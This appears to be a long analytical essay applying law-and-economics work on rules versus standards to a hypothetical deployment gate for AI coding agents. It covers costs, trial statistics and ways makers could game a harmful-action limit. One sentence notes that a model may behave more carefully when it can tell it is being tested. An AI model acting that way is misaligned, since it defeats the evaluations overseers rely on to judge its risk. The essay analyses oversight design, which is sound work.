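A lawmaker who fears that a rule will soon become outdated can wait before making it. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2004) analyses this choice by treating a new law as an investment. The lawmaker cannot recover much of the money spent on drafting, the benefits are uncertain because circumstances may change, and the lawmaker usually does not need to act at once. Economists call the opportunity to invest later a real option. The option is valuable because the lawmaker may learn in time that the investment would fail, but waiting also forgoes the benefits that the law would have produced meanwhile.

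Suppose the gate's author expects a new generation of coding agents in six months. The limit costs $600,000 to write, and there is a 30% chance that it would suit the new agents and last another two years. Otherwise it would be useless once they arrive. Writing the limit now has an expected gain of $192,000, while waiting and writing it only if it suits the new agents has an expected gain of $252,000. Waiting gives up $360,000 of savings on the next 6 requests, but it avoids a 70% chance of wasting $600,000, an expected loss of $420,000. The author should therefore wait, even though writing the limit now would pay on average. If the chance that the limit would suit the new agents were 50%, the author should write it now.

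Deffains and Obidzinski (2009) concluded in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* that the less precise a law is, the shorter the delay should be. A vague text costs less to write and is more likely to still work after circumstances change, so there is less to gain from waiting. If the gate's author could draw up rough guidance for $100,000 that saved $25,000 per request, the savings from four requests would cover the cost in four months. The author could publish the guidance immediately and still decide on the precise limit when the new agents arrived.

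Parisi and colleagues also extended their model to cases where enacting a law early produces information. A provisional limit on harmful actions at a deployment gate could have this effect. Makers would all have to count such actions in the same way for six months, and whoever wrote the limit might learn more from those counts than from another study.

Kaplow objects to waiting because people keep paying for the standard in the meantime. If 1,000 disputes arise before the lawmaker acts, and each costs $50,000, the delay costs $50 million. That would pay for a very thorough study, and for another if the first rule turned out badly. At the gate with 12 requests a year, two years of delay cost $1.44 million, more than the cost of writing the $600,000 rule twice. Waiting makes most sense when the rule's author expects specific information soon, as in the example of the new agents. A general hope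 that the field will settle is a poor reason to wait, because the cost rises with every request and the field may not settle.

### Reasons to stay with a decision

Flexibility can also weaken the incentives that a law is meant to create. Anderlini, Felli and Riboni (2008), in *Statute Law or Case Law?*, compared a system where a statute commits every court to the same decision with one where courts follow precedent if it applies and otherwise decide as they see fit. Each court hears one case from a varied pool and can make a tough decision or a weak one. Tough decisions encourage people to behave well beforehand, but by the time of the trial the parties have already acted, and a weak decision leaves them better off. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out.

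Precedent restrains courts for a while, because a tough decision makes it more likely that later courts will have to be tough too. But as precedents build up, each new one affects later courts less, while the temptation to be lenient stays just as strong. In the model, courts eventually become lenient, however little they discount the future. Statutes are therefore better when cases are similar and change slowly. When cases vary widely or change often, flexibility matters more than commitment, so case law is better.

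Anderlini and colleagues cite a study by Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2008) of 465 US state appeal decisions in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. For about 20 years, courts increasingly agreed that people could not sue in tort over purely economic losses. From the early 1990s, they allowed more and more exceptions. This is what the model predicts for maturing case law, though evidence from one doctrine in one industry cannot rule out other explanations.

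Gate reviewers face a similar temptation. By the time the coding agent's maker applies, it has already built the agent, and 495 clients may be waiting. If the agent falls slightly short of what the reviewer would have wanted, approval may look better than an expensive rebuild. Makers who expect this will build agents that fall slightly short. The temptation is weaker than in a court because the harm hasn't happened yet, so the reviewer can still take it into account. It is probably strongest at internal gates, where the reviewer's employer would pay for the rebuild.

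Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives a different reason for stability that applies even when everyone agrees a better rule exists. Suppose a factory installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to comply with pollution rules. A new type of scrubber is cheaper and removes more smoke, so any new factory should install it. The old factory, however, would have to buy the new scrubber and perhaps alter the building to fit it, while the public would gain only the difference in smoke removed. If the change costs more than that difference is worth, the law should let the old factory keep its scrubber, an exemption lawyers call grandfathering. Where the law cannot treat old and new factories differently, Shavell recommends keeping the old rule until the benefits at new factories outweigh the net loss from replacing scrubbers at old ones.

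A gate's author could apply the same test to safeguards in AI agents. Suppose an agent would cause expected losses of $200,000 a year without a safeguard, $40,000 with the one it has and $10,000 with a newer one. Its maker plans to retire it in a year, and replacing the safeguard would cost $50,000. The replacement would prevent only $30,000 of losses, so the author should exempt this agent. Building the newer safeguard into a new agent would cost $20,000, and the author should require it.

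Shavell limits the argument to durable precautions, which include staff training as well as equipment. Inspecting a tank for leaks is not a durable precaution, because last year's inspections do not reduce the cost of this year's. Monitoring an agent's logs and repeating its safety tests are similar, so the rule-writer can change the rules on them whenever conditions change. The case for stability may also be weaker for software than for factories. A maker can often send a new safeguard to all its clients in a single update, and a retrofit has more time to recover its cost if the agent will stay in service for many years.

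Exemptions can also last too long. Shavell criticises the treatment of old American power plants, whose owners could maintain and substantially modify them without losing their exemption from newer pollution rules. An AI gate would have the same problem if an agent kept its exemption after its maker replaced the underlying model. The gate's designer could avoid this by ending the exemption whenever the maker changes the model.

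### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommends regulating frontier AI in stages. At first, lawmakers should mostly require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor compliance, and governments should urgently build regulators' expertise. As good practices emerge, the requirements should probably become more like rules. Some could be rules from the start, such as a list of the information developers must report about their models. Others, such as controls on training data, should stay abstract for now because nobody fully understands what risks a dataset may pose.

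*From Principles to Rules* states seven assumptions behind this advice.

| Assumption | What follows from it, according to Schuett and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A. People understand frontier risks poorly, and the risks change quickly | Regulation has to adapt, and regulators need discretion |
| B. Many safety practices are still new | It is often unclear which practices a rule should require |
| C. Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Fixed rules would discourage them from finding better ones |
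| D. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Developers need close oversight, but this could favour either rules or principles |
| E. Regulators have limited expertise and information | Developers should have to work out what is safe |
| F. Regulators can judge a practice more easily than they can prescribe one | Principles are more feasible than detailed rules |
| G. Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | The extra uncertainty of principles is tolerable |

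Assumptions A and D are still hard to dispute in late 2026, since the systems keep changing and developers still profit from wider use. The others are easier to dispute, especially for deployment gates. Assumption G assumed only a handful of frontier developers, each with millions of customers. Many companies that apply at a gate are more like the coding agent's maker, which has 5 clients and could run out of money while it waits for a reviewer to decide what "acceptable" means. Schuett and colleagues limit their proposal to frontier developers and recommend lighter regulation for everyone else, so their argument does not support using a vague standard for small makers.

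Assumption F is plausible for a single decision, but in the running example 36 reviews under a standard would take an extra $1.44 million of the reviewers' time, while the rule would cost $600,000. Assumption F is also in tension with E. A reviewer who lacks expertise may find it easier to judge a safety case than to write a rule, but is also more likely to miss what the safety case leaves out. How far E still holds depends on the regulator, since some may have hired experts since 2024.

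Assumption B has probably weakened since 2024. Companies have published capability thresholds, and several designs for agent gates now include numerical pass marks. This makes a rule easier to draft, although a published number may still be the wrong one. Assumption C is less convincing for deployment than for training. Developers know most about how to train a model, but a client may be the first to see what an agent does to the client's files.

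Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that rules can also come first, as in American nuclear power, where regulators began with concrete rules written by their own experts and later moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues would rely more on rules if adequate safety measures already existed, if people outside the frontier companies could improve those measures equally well, and if legal certainty were a main aim. A gate's author could check these conditions separately for each requirement. A requirement to report incidents might meet them years before a requirement to judge whether an agent is trying to deceive its testers.

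One economic model also supports starting with rigid law. *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth* (Anderlini, Felli and colleagues, 2010) models a firm deciding how much to spend on research that might produce a better technology. Under a rigid system, lawmakers set a single level of precaution before anyone knows whether the research will succeed, while under a flexible system they set it afterwards. Once a new technology exists, flexible lawmakers may regulate it heavily to protect consumers. Firms foresee this and do less research. The temptation to regulate heavily is greatest at an early stage, so rigid law works better then. Flexible law works better at an intermediate stage, when the law most needs to change, and the two lead to the same results for mature technologies.

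The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about what lawmakers know. Lawmakers in the 2010 model cannot write a separate law for each technology, but they know how well any given law would work under each one. Schuett and colleagues assume that nobody knows this yet for frontier AI. Another reason for early rigidity in the model is that it encourages research, though rigid law can encourage too much research. Someone designing a gate may care less about the pace of research than about the agents under review. The model is still relevant, because makers will hesitate to invest in a new kind of agent if they expect the reviewer to invent strict conditions once they have built it.

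### Making a rule last longer or cost less

Besides starting with principles and moving to rules later, an author can respond to change by writing a rule now and arranging for someone to revise it. Salvador lists mandatory reviews and temporary legislation among the remedies that scholars have proposed. Early writers on obsolete statutes worried that legislatures were much better at passing laws than repealing them, and a review date at least forces someone to reexamine the law. If reviewing the coding agent's rule costs $50,000 a year, that is only about 7% of the $720,000 the rule saves annually.

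However, a date set in advance will rarely match a criterion's useful life. With an annual review, a test that goes stale after four months would remain in force for another eight, and the reviewer would pass about 8 more agents on evidence that no longer meant much. The author could instead require a review after a warning sign, such as ten passes in a row or a serious accident involving an agent that had passed. Makers may also time their requests for before or after a review, depending on how they expect the rule to change. If the rule expires automatically and its replacement is late, the reviewer has to use a standard that nobody has prepared.

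Legislatures can also put a goal in the statute and let an agency set the numbers. An agency can usually amend a number faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and in Fon and Parisi's model that speed makes a more detailed law worthwhile. For this to work, the agency needs enough expertise, which assumption E puts in doubt, and it must resist pressure from the companies it regulates. Quick amendment also makes the number less useful as guidance. The coding agent's maker has less reason to spend $20,000 on an approval step if the agency may drop or replace the requirement before the product is ready.

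Delegating only the part that goes out of date quickly would reduce this problem. The statute or the company's policy could fix the limit on harmful actions for three years, and the agency or review board could choose new test tasks every few months. Makers would know from the start how safe their agents had to be, though not exactly which tasks the agents would face. They might still object that harder tasks make the same limit stricter, so the agency or board would have to show that the old and new tasks were comparable, which would make each replacement more expensive.

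*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) makes the more radical argument that better prediction and communication technology would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, and a machine would use data to work out what each person should do to meet it in their circumstances. It would then send that person a precise instruction, which the paper calls a microdirective. A driver might receive a speed limit calculated for the current road, weather and time. The instruction would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the case as a standard.

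For a gate, such a machine might take a coding agent's design and list the safeguards the agent needs before it can serve 500 clients. The maker would not have to predict a reviewer's decision, and the author would not have to write a new limit for every kind of agent. But someone would have to decide how the machine should weigh the agent's benefits against its risks, for example how many saved hours of programmers' time are worth one erased database. A standard lets reviewers put off that question until a case requires an answer, whereas the machine can't issue any instructions until someone has answered it. Makers would also need a way to challenge surprising instructions, which would be difficult if nobody could explain how the machine had reached them.

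Frequent updates would also be hard to comply with. Drivers can slow down within seconds of receiving a new limit, but the coding agent's maker may need months to add a safeguard, and by then the machine might require a different one. The author could keep each instruction fixed for a year after the maker received it. The maker could then plan around it again, but the instruction would again risk becoming outdated.

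If the machine cost $3 million to build and check and saved $60,000 per request, it would need 50 requests to break even, which would take a little over four years at 12 requests a year. It would have to stay accurate that long, even though it had been trained on data from older agents that might behave quite differently from new ones. It would also get only 12 new cases a year as training data, whereas a machine that sets speed limits could use data from millions of journeys a day.

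## The theory of misfit and gaming at a fixed line

Even an up-to-date criterion can give the wrong answer. The coding agent's limit of 2 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks will block some agents that are safe enough and pass some that are not. Any short criterion makes mistakes of this kind, and luck in the trial produces more. Applicants can cause further mistakes because they know where the limit is and can change what the reviewer measures.

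### Why a rule misses its purpose in some cases

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, traces the misfit to every rule being a generalisation. A law that lets people drive at sixteen rests on a belief about when people become responsible, and that belief is only generally true. The law is over-inclusive because it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it licenses some reckless adults. Even a rule that fits every case its author can think of may fail in one nobody imagined, a possibility philosophers call open texture.

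For Schauer, a generalisation becomes a rule only when officials follow it even in the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a restaurant has a sign reading "No dogs allowed" and a customer arrives with a well-behaved guide dog. A manager who judges each dog by whether it will disturb anyone, and so lets this one in, is using the sign as a rule of thumb, while a manager who turns it away is applying a rule. Schauer also describes a position between these, in which an official looks for the best decision each time but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration.

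A gate reviewer faces the same choice when an agent takes 3 harmful actions, all of them trivial. If the reviewer approves it, and would approve any other agent that seemed safe despite its count, makers can no longer rely on the limit. Having a rule at all therefore means accepting some misfit. As DeCew explains in a review of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer does not regard an over- or under-inclusive rule as defective, though each bad result raises the question of whether to keep or revise the rule.

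A further problem is that officials who find a rule's results unacceptable tend to evade it without saying so, and continue to use their discretion out of sight (Sunstein 1995, *Problems with Rules*). A reviewer who thinks the agent is safe could decide that one of the 3 harmful actions was not really harmful and record a pass with 2. The next maker to read that file would not learn that the reviewer had forgiven a trivial slip.

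### A fairer comparison

Kaplow objects that people who call rules over- and under-inclusive have usually compared a simple rule with a complex standard. A thorough medical examination leads to fewer mistakes about which pilots are fit to fly than an age limit does, but only because it covers more facts. A rule's author could list those facts in advance, as in Diver's tables.

Kaplow also argues that a frequently used rule can be more precise than a standard. Suppose the coding gate's author wants to weight harmful actions by severity, so that erasing a database counts for far more than misnaming a file. Setting the weights would require a $90,000 study of clients' losses, and the better decisions would be worth $15,000 per request. Over 36 requests the weights are worth $540,000, so the author of a rule should pay for the study. A reviewer deciding a single request under a standard would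 spend $90,000 to gain $15,000, and so will judge severity by impression unless the study will also guide later decisions.

Kaplow's objection refutes the claim that rules are inherently cruder than standards, but some of the misfit remains. If a new agent hands its work to other agents, the list of weights may not cover harm that those agents do. Detail also costs money each time someone applies the rule, so rule-writers often keep rules short even when they know how to write longer ones. And a detailed rule that sorts agents well may stop doing so once their makers study it.

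### Luck in the trial

Even the right limit has to be checked in a trial of limited size. The coding gate's author wants to admit agents whose true rate is at most 2 harmful actions per 10,000 tasks, and therefore allows at most 2 in a trial of that length. If harmful actions occur independently and at a steady rate, their number in a trial follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. An agent whose true rate is λ per 10,000 tasks then passes with probability

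$$P(X \le 2) = e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right).$$

An unsafe agent with a true rate of 3 passes 42% of the time, and an acceptably safe one with a true rate of 1 fails 8% of the time. The table shows how these chances change if the maker gets three attempts, and if the trial is ten times as long.

| True rate per 10,000 tasks | Passes one trial (limit 2) | Passes at least one of three trials | Passes one trial of 100,000 tasks (limit 20) |
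|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2 | 68% | 97% | 56% |
| 3 | 42% | 81% | 4% |
| 5 | 12% | 33% | under 1% |

Allowing three attempts removes most of the gate's protection. If makers submit equal numbers of agents with true rates of 1 and 3, half of the agents deployed without a gate would be unsafe. A gate that allows one trial per agent lowers that share to 32%, but one that allows up to three lowers it only to 45%.

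The same amount of testing would work better as one trial of 30,000 tasks with a limit of 6. That trial would pass the unsafe agent 21% of the time instead of 81%, and would fail the safe one only 3% of the time. A stricter limit on the short trial takes less testing, but it mostly reduces wrong passes by increasing wrong failures. With a limit of 0, the unsafe agent passes only 5% of the time, but the safe one fails 63% of the time.

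These figures probably overstate the trial's reliability, because harmful actions are likely to come in clusters. One faulty habit might damage twenty files in an afternoon and then none for weeks. Counts then vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, so a reviewer learns less about the true rate from 10,000 tasks. A reviewer applying a standard faces the same chance variation, but can consider the cause of each harmful action as well as the total.

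### When gaming pays

A maker can also improve its chances on purpose, by changing what the reviewer measures without changing the risk. Whether such gaming pays is a comparison of costs. Let *V* be what the maker gains by passing, Δ the amount by which a manoeuvre raises its chance of passing, and *g* what the manoeuvre costs. A maker that cares only about money will go ahead if

$$V\Delta > g.$$

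For the coding agent, *V* is $5 million. If another trial costs $30,000, a maker whose agent has a true rate of 3 and has just failed will try again as often as the rule allows, because a 42% chance of passing next time is worth $2.1 million.

Worse, gaming can replace real improvement. Suppose the maker could cut the true rate from 3 to 1 for $1.5 million. With a single attempt, this would raise its chance of passing from 42% to 92%, a gain worth about $2.5 million, so the maker would pay for the work. With three attempts, the chance would rise only from 81% to nearly 100%, a gain worth less than $1 million, so the maker would leave the agent as it was.

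Makers have several ways of moving the measurement at a gate.

- A maker can run the trial many times and submit the best result, or ask for a new trial after each small change to the agent.
- It can choose an easy test. Say that an agent takes 1 harmful action per 10,000 tasks on routine repairs, which are 80% of clients' work, and 11 per 10,000 on changes to databases, which are the other 20%. Its true rate is 3, but it passes a trial of routine repairs 92% of the time.
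- It can split one expansion into several small ones. If only an expansion of 50 clients or more needs approval, a maker can go from 5 clients to 500 in eleven steps without ever applying.
- It can relabel a release. A rule for new agents may not cover a rebuilt agent that goes out as an "update", and a rule that exempts pilot projects may not cover a pilot with 500 clients.

A model may also behave more carefully when it can tell that it is being tested, and the test will then understate the risk even if the developer has not tried to game it.

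Most of these manoeuvres can also be done for good reasons. Engineers repeat tests to find faults, and going from 5 clients to 500 in steps is usually safer than doing it all at once. A rule that counts attempts or steps will therefore catch careful makers as well as evasive ones. Lawmakers face the same problem wherever a duty depends on a number, including the legal thresholds where economists have measured bunching and limits on the computing power used in training.

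The gate's author can answer each trick with another rule. The new rules could count every attempt towards the total, draw tasks at random from clients' own logs, and add up expansions over a year. These repairs are sensible, and some take little effort. But each one creates another fixed line that makers can study.

### What tax law does about avoidance

Tax lawyers have long dealt with this cycle. Weisbach (1999) argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* that avoidance undermines the ordinary case for simple rules. Rule writers usually save money by writing for common cases and tolerating mistakes in rare ones, which works only while the rare cases stay rare. They do stay rare under a speed limit, because drivers don't create strange road conditions to escape it. But taxpayers choose the form of their transactions, and once an adviser finds an odd one that the rules undertax, many clients will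 want it. Legislators then write a rule for that transaction, which lengthens the tax code and leaves new gaps.

For example, a company can pay its shareholders a dividend or buy back some of their shares. If it buys the same proportion of each shareholder's shares, they all end up with cash and the same percentage of the company as before, as they would after a dividend. Yet a rule based only on the form of the deal would tax the buyback as a sale.

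The same thing could happen at the coding gate. Suppose the trial misses most of the harm from agents that work overnight through scheduled jobs, and that a wrong approval costs clients $1 million. If 1 agent in 50 works this way, the gap costs an average of $20,000 per request. That raises the rule's break-even point from 10 requests to 15, and the author may reasonably leave the gap alone. But if makers notice that scheduled jobs help an agent pass, and half of them adopt the design, the gap costs $500,000 per request. The rule saves only $60,000 per request, so a standard would then be cheaper for any number of requests, provided that reviewers could catch what the trial missed.

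Weisbach proposes keeping the rules and adding an anti-abuse standard, which lets officials override a rule when someone uses it to defeat its purpose. The rules can then stay fairly short because drafters don't have to foresee every odd transaction. The US Treasury adopted a standard of this kind for partnerships in 1995. Congress added the economic substance doctrine to the tax code in 2010. Courts had developed that doctrine to deny tax benefits to deals that achieved little else.

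A gate's author could likewise let the reviewer refuse an agent that meets the limit if its maker designed the trial to lower the count rather than to measure the risk. If reviewers investigated 1 request in 10, at $40,000 per investigation, the clause would cost an average of $4,000 per request, and the rule would still break even at 11 requests. But if the wording were so vague that every honest maker spent $20,000 working out whether the clause applied, the rule would need 17 requests to break even.

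Tax law suggests that loose wording is a danger. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, describes anti-abuse doctrines that use multifactor tests, which weigh the facts of the taxpayer's case but ignore the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which makes decisions inconsistent, and some scholars attack the doctrines for having no basis in the statute's text. Choi would turn them into presumptions that the statute's text or purpose can rebut. The clause at a gate could likewise refer to the limit's purpose. A trial that runs only at night may look suspicious on a checklist, but it is a fair test of an agent that will work only at night.

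Schauer's example of a restaurant with a sign about dogs shows why such a clause may meet resistance. Admitting a guide dog narrows the rule, while using the sign to exclude bears and pigs widens it, and an official who widens a rule seems to claim more authority. Schauer adds that this intuition depends on which official mistakes one thinks worse. In tax law, the government may look past the form of a deal, but taxpayers who chose that form usually may not do so. There is a good case for a similar bias at deployment gates. A mistaken refusal stops one maker's sales for a while, but a mistaken exception exposes 500 clients to an unsafe agent, so reviewers should probably have more freedom to refuse an agent that passed than to excuse one that failed.

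### When nobody knows where the line is

Under a pure standard, a maker doesn't know where the reviewer will draw the line, so it can't stop just short of it. That makes some gaming harder, but uncertainty can lead even honest people to take too much care or too little, as Kaplow noted of negligence law. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) works out when each happens.

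One of their examples is a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railroad chooses a level of risk *x*. Its gain is *B*(*x*), since it saves money on equipment that stops sparks, and the expected harm to its neighbours is *L*(*x*). The best level for society is *x*\*, where a little more risk adds as much to the railroad's gain as to the harm. The railroad does not know how much risk a court will allow. It knows only the chance *F*(*x*) that the permitted level will turn out to be below *x*, in which case it must pay for all the harm. Its expected profit is therefore *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*), and starting from *x*\*, a little more risk changes that profit by

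$$[1-F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*) - F'(x^*)\,L(x^*).$$

The term before the minus sign is positive because the railroad may escape liability, so it expects to pay for only part of any extra harm. This gives it an incentive to take too much risk. The term after the minus sign works against this incentive, because extra risk also raises the chance that the railroad must pay for all of the harm. The railroad will be too careful if the second term is larger than the first and too careless if it is smaller.

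The penalty for a slight violation matters a great deal. If a liable railroad paid only for the harm above the permitted level, barely crossing the line would cost it almost nothing. The second effect would vanish, and uncertainty could only make the railroad too careless.

A deployment gate, where a maker that barely misses the line loses all of *V*, corresponds to a case that Calfee and Craswell also analyse, in which everyone found liable pays the same fine. With *V* in place of the fine, a little more risk changes the maker's expected profit by

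$$L'(x^*) - V F'(x^*).$$

Suppose one more harmful action per 10,000 tasks would cost clients $200,000. With *V* at $5 million, the maker's expected loss matches the clients' only if that extra action raises the chance of refusal by 4 percentage points. A maker with a fair idea of what the reviewer wants might expect a rise of 20 points, worth $1 million, and would build in too much safety. A maker that sees the decision as almost random might expect a rise of 1 point, worth $50,000, and would build in too little.

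A written limit does not fix this if the trial is short, because the maker knows exactly what the limit is but not what its own count will be. In the Poisson example, cutting the true rate from 2 to 1 raises the chance of passing a single trial from 68% to 92%. The maker would spend up to $1.2 million on that improvement, although it prevents only $200,000 of harm to clients.

Calfee and Craswell suggest correcting such incentives by raising or lowering the penalty for a slight violation. A gate's author can lower it by replacing the single jump to 500 clients with five steps of about 100, each with its own limit. If the steps are equally valuable, each line is worth $1 million instead of $5 million. Makers then have less reason to be overly cautious and less to gain by gaming any one line. The steps require more reviews, which add a modest expense under a rule but a large one under a standard.

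Heavy fines for gaming are a less attractive fix. Economists have traditionally advised authorities who catch half of all offenders to double the penalty. Calfee and Craswell found that this works for an uncertain standard only if the penalty starts at zero at the line. When violators pay for all the harm they cause, the right multiplier is always smaller than this rule implies, and sometimes less than one, because the larger penalty also deters people who might be over the line. If a gate had a vague anti-avoidance clause and large fines, honest makers would probably spend too much on proving that their trials were fair.

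Uncertainty hurts applicants even when it hardly changes their conduct. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that a firm already at its best level of compliance gains little by adjusting it slightly, whereas a greater chance of disapproval directly reduces its expected profit. They use this to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. So a maker that asks for a written limit is not necessarily planning to game it. Makers might even accept a limit of 1 at the coding gate in exchange for having it in writing.

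### Applicants who hide what safety would cost

Standards also invite a form of manipulation that rules prevent. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator that wants banks to hold more capital, but only if this does not cost them too much. Each bank knows its own cost but the regulator doesn't, so it has to guess when it writes a rule. Under a standard, it can watch how much capital the banks choose to hold and then set one requirement for all of them. A bank that chose too little must raise more, at an additional cost.

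With many small banks, the regulator can learn a lot by watching what they do. One of the paper's numerical examples can be adapted to a safeguard for coding agents that prevents $500,000 of harm per maker. The safeguard costs some makers $100,000 and others $1 million, and adding or removing it later costs another $50,000. The regulator has no idea what share of makers has the low cost. A rule requiring the safeguard would lose an average of $50,000 per maker, so the best rule is not to require it, which gains nothing. Under a standard, the makers with low costs install the safeguard and the others wait. The regulator then makes it compulsory if more than 55% have installed it, for an average gain of $76,000 per maker. The more uncertain the regulator is about costs at the start, the more it gains from using a standard.

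A single large maker has a reason to mislead the regulator. If leaving out the safeguard convinced the regulator that the safeguard was expensive, and so earned a lenient requirement, a maker with low costs would leave it out too. In the model, high-cost and low-cost makers therefore act alike, so the regulator can't infer their costs from what they do. The maker does best when the safeguard is expensive to add later, because it can leave the safeguard out knowing that the regulator will not think a rebuild worth the money. Anderlini and colleagues found a similar leniency in courts, but here the maker causes it deliberately. A regulator avoids the problem by announcing a rule before the maker builds anything.

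Kotowski and colleagues do not conclude that a large applicant always calls for a rule. When changing course is moderately expensive, a single maker may install the safeguard for fear of having to add it later. If the regulator turns out to be lenient, only a maker for whom the safeguard is very expensive will remove it, which is what the regulator would have wanted. Makers in the model also have only two options. If they had more, the regulator could learn something about their costs from their choices. The paper also suggests a hybrid in which a rule first excludes the laxest options and the regulator applies a standard to the rest after applicants have acted.

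### Two kinds of manipulation

A maker that games a written limit misleads the reviewer about how dangerous its agent is, whereas one that manipulates a standard may report the danger truthfully and mislead the reviewer only about the cost of reducing it. Gaming the limit is probably worse for clients, because they believe that the agent meets a limit it does not meet. When a maker manipulates a standard in this way, clients know how dangerous the agent is, although they could have had a safer one.

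Any maker, however small, can game its trial by picking easy tasks, and others can copy the method once one maker has shown that it works. Hiding the cost of a safeguard helps only a maker whose conduct can sway the reviewer, such as the sole applicant at a regulator's gate or the main product team at a company's internal one. Reviewers have a better chance of detecting easy tasks than hidden costs, because they can ask for a record of every trial and compare the test tasks with clients' logs. A maker that quietly leaves out a cheap safeguard may have no document that shows how little it cost.

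This complicates the cost model's result that a written limit suits thirty small makers and a reviewer's judgment suits a single large one. A trick for passing the limit would spread quickly among the thirty, and the single large maker has the most influence over what a standard comes to require. With thirty small makers, the gate's author could keep the written limit and let the reviewer refuse an agent whose maker rigged the trial. With one large maker, the author could write down only the safeguards that are expensive to add later, such as the approval step before an agent deletes files, and let the reviewer judge whatever the maker can change in a day.

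## Experiments on precise and vague instructions

The theory so far mostly assumes that makers and reviewers calculate carefully. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, asked what changes if they have the biases that psychologists find in ordinary people. Some of the resulting predictions favour rules and others favour standards. Experimenters have since tested several of them.

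### What psychology predicts

Korobkin's example of a clear line is a law against noise above 100 decibels at night. Economists would expect a selfish neighbour to play music at 99 decibels, even if closing a window would spare the person trying to sleep next door. Korobkin adds that considerate neighbours may do the same, because people take a clear rule as a sign of what the community expects. The same signal can also lead some people who would have played their music louder to turn it down to be neighbourly. At the coding gate, a limit of 2 harmful actions might spur some makers to improve their agents, but a maker whose agent takes only 1 might stop worrying about the next version.

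Under a vague law, people who dislike risk will keep well away from anything that might be prohibited. But people also tend to interpret ambiguous information in their own favour, which psychologists call the self-serving bias. In experiments that Korobkin cites, people playing the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit read the facts and thought they favoured their own side. Makers with this bias would think their agents' risk "acceptably low" too soon, so they would make more premature requests under a standard than the cost model assumes. Korobkin does not claim to know whether caution or self-serving optimism is stronger.

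Adjudicators are prone to hindsight bias. People who know that an accident happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, so a court deciding whether someone took reasonable care will tend to be too strict. A court that only has to establish how fast a car was going does not face this problem. A gate's reviewer mostly avoids hindsight bias on a first request, because wider use hasn't started. The bias could affect a later review if an agent erases a client's database and its maker then asks for another expansion. Korobkin notes that even experienced decision-makers have trouble resisting the bias, but that withholding the outcome from whoever judges the conduct sometimes helps. A company could ask one reviewer to judge an agent's safeguards before seeing the incident log.

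### A yellow light

Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, tested what people do when a rule leaves them room for excuses. Each of 1,620 online workers in the United States had to move a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finish line. Everyone started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost a point every second until they finished. The instructions said the rule was to wait for the green light, which came after 12 seconds. Nobody punished those who went early. In half of the eight groups, the light turned yellow after 9 seconds, which American traffic lights do not do before green.

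Adding a yellow light reduced the share of people who waited for green from 58% to 39%. Each group had about 200 people, so the true drop probably lies between 9 and 29 percentage points. The share who went on red did not change. The extra violations came from people who went on yellow, which earned them at most 15 pence more than waiting for green.

In some groups, people also watched a recording of an earlier participant. When the light had no yellow phase, seeing someone immediately jump the red light cut compliance from 58% to 47%, and seeing someone go at 9 seconds cut it to 39%. Seeing someone wait raised it only to 64%. A bad example combined with the yellow light lowered compliance no more than either did alone, which suggests that many people need only one excuse to disobey. Another 1,606 people rated how acceptable each action was and disapproved less of bending the rule when the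 light had a yellow phase.

*Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) found no such effect from vagueness alone. When participants knew nothing about how other people behaved, rules and standards produced similar compliance. A difference appeared once participants learned about social norms, and norms of disobedience had a much stronger effect than norms of obedience. A second study found that self-interest interacted with ambiguity in a similar way. This interaction may explain why the traffic light experiment had a different result, since every second of waiting cost participants money. Both papers suggest that people follow bad examples more readily than good ones.

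The yellow light made a written rule ambiguous rather than replacing it with a standard, so the result applies most directly to loose words inside a written limit. A maker who decides that deleting a test file was not "harmful", or that a rebuilt agent is only an "update", is much like someone facing a yellow light. If other makers see that such a reading worked, they will probably copy it.

### Detail that tells people how to do the job

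Precise instructions can also help. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, asked people to edit a document under either general or detailed instructions. The experimenters also varied whether the instructions mentioned good faith and whether anyone would review the work. They measured editing quality separately from compliance, since someone can follow instructions and still do a poor job.

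Boussalis and colleagues expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to increase compliance but damage performance and trust. They expected detail to work better alongside an appeal to good faith. They found that detailed instructions led to better performance than vague ones in editing, a task where people need guidance.

This fits Kaplow's argument that people make better choices when they can learn what the law requires. But a gate's author may know less about building a safe agent than the maker does, while whoever writes instructions for an editor usually knows what a good edit looks like. A limit of 2 harmful actions also gives an engineer no guidance on how to meet it. A list of required safeguards, such as human approval before the agent deletes a file, is closer to what the editors received, but it will help only if the list is right.

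### Accountants near a bright line

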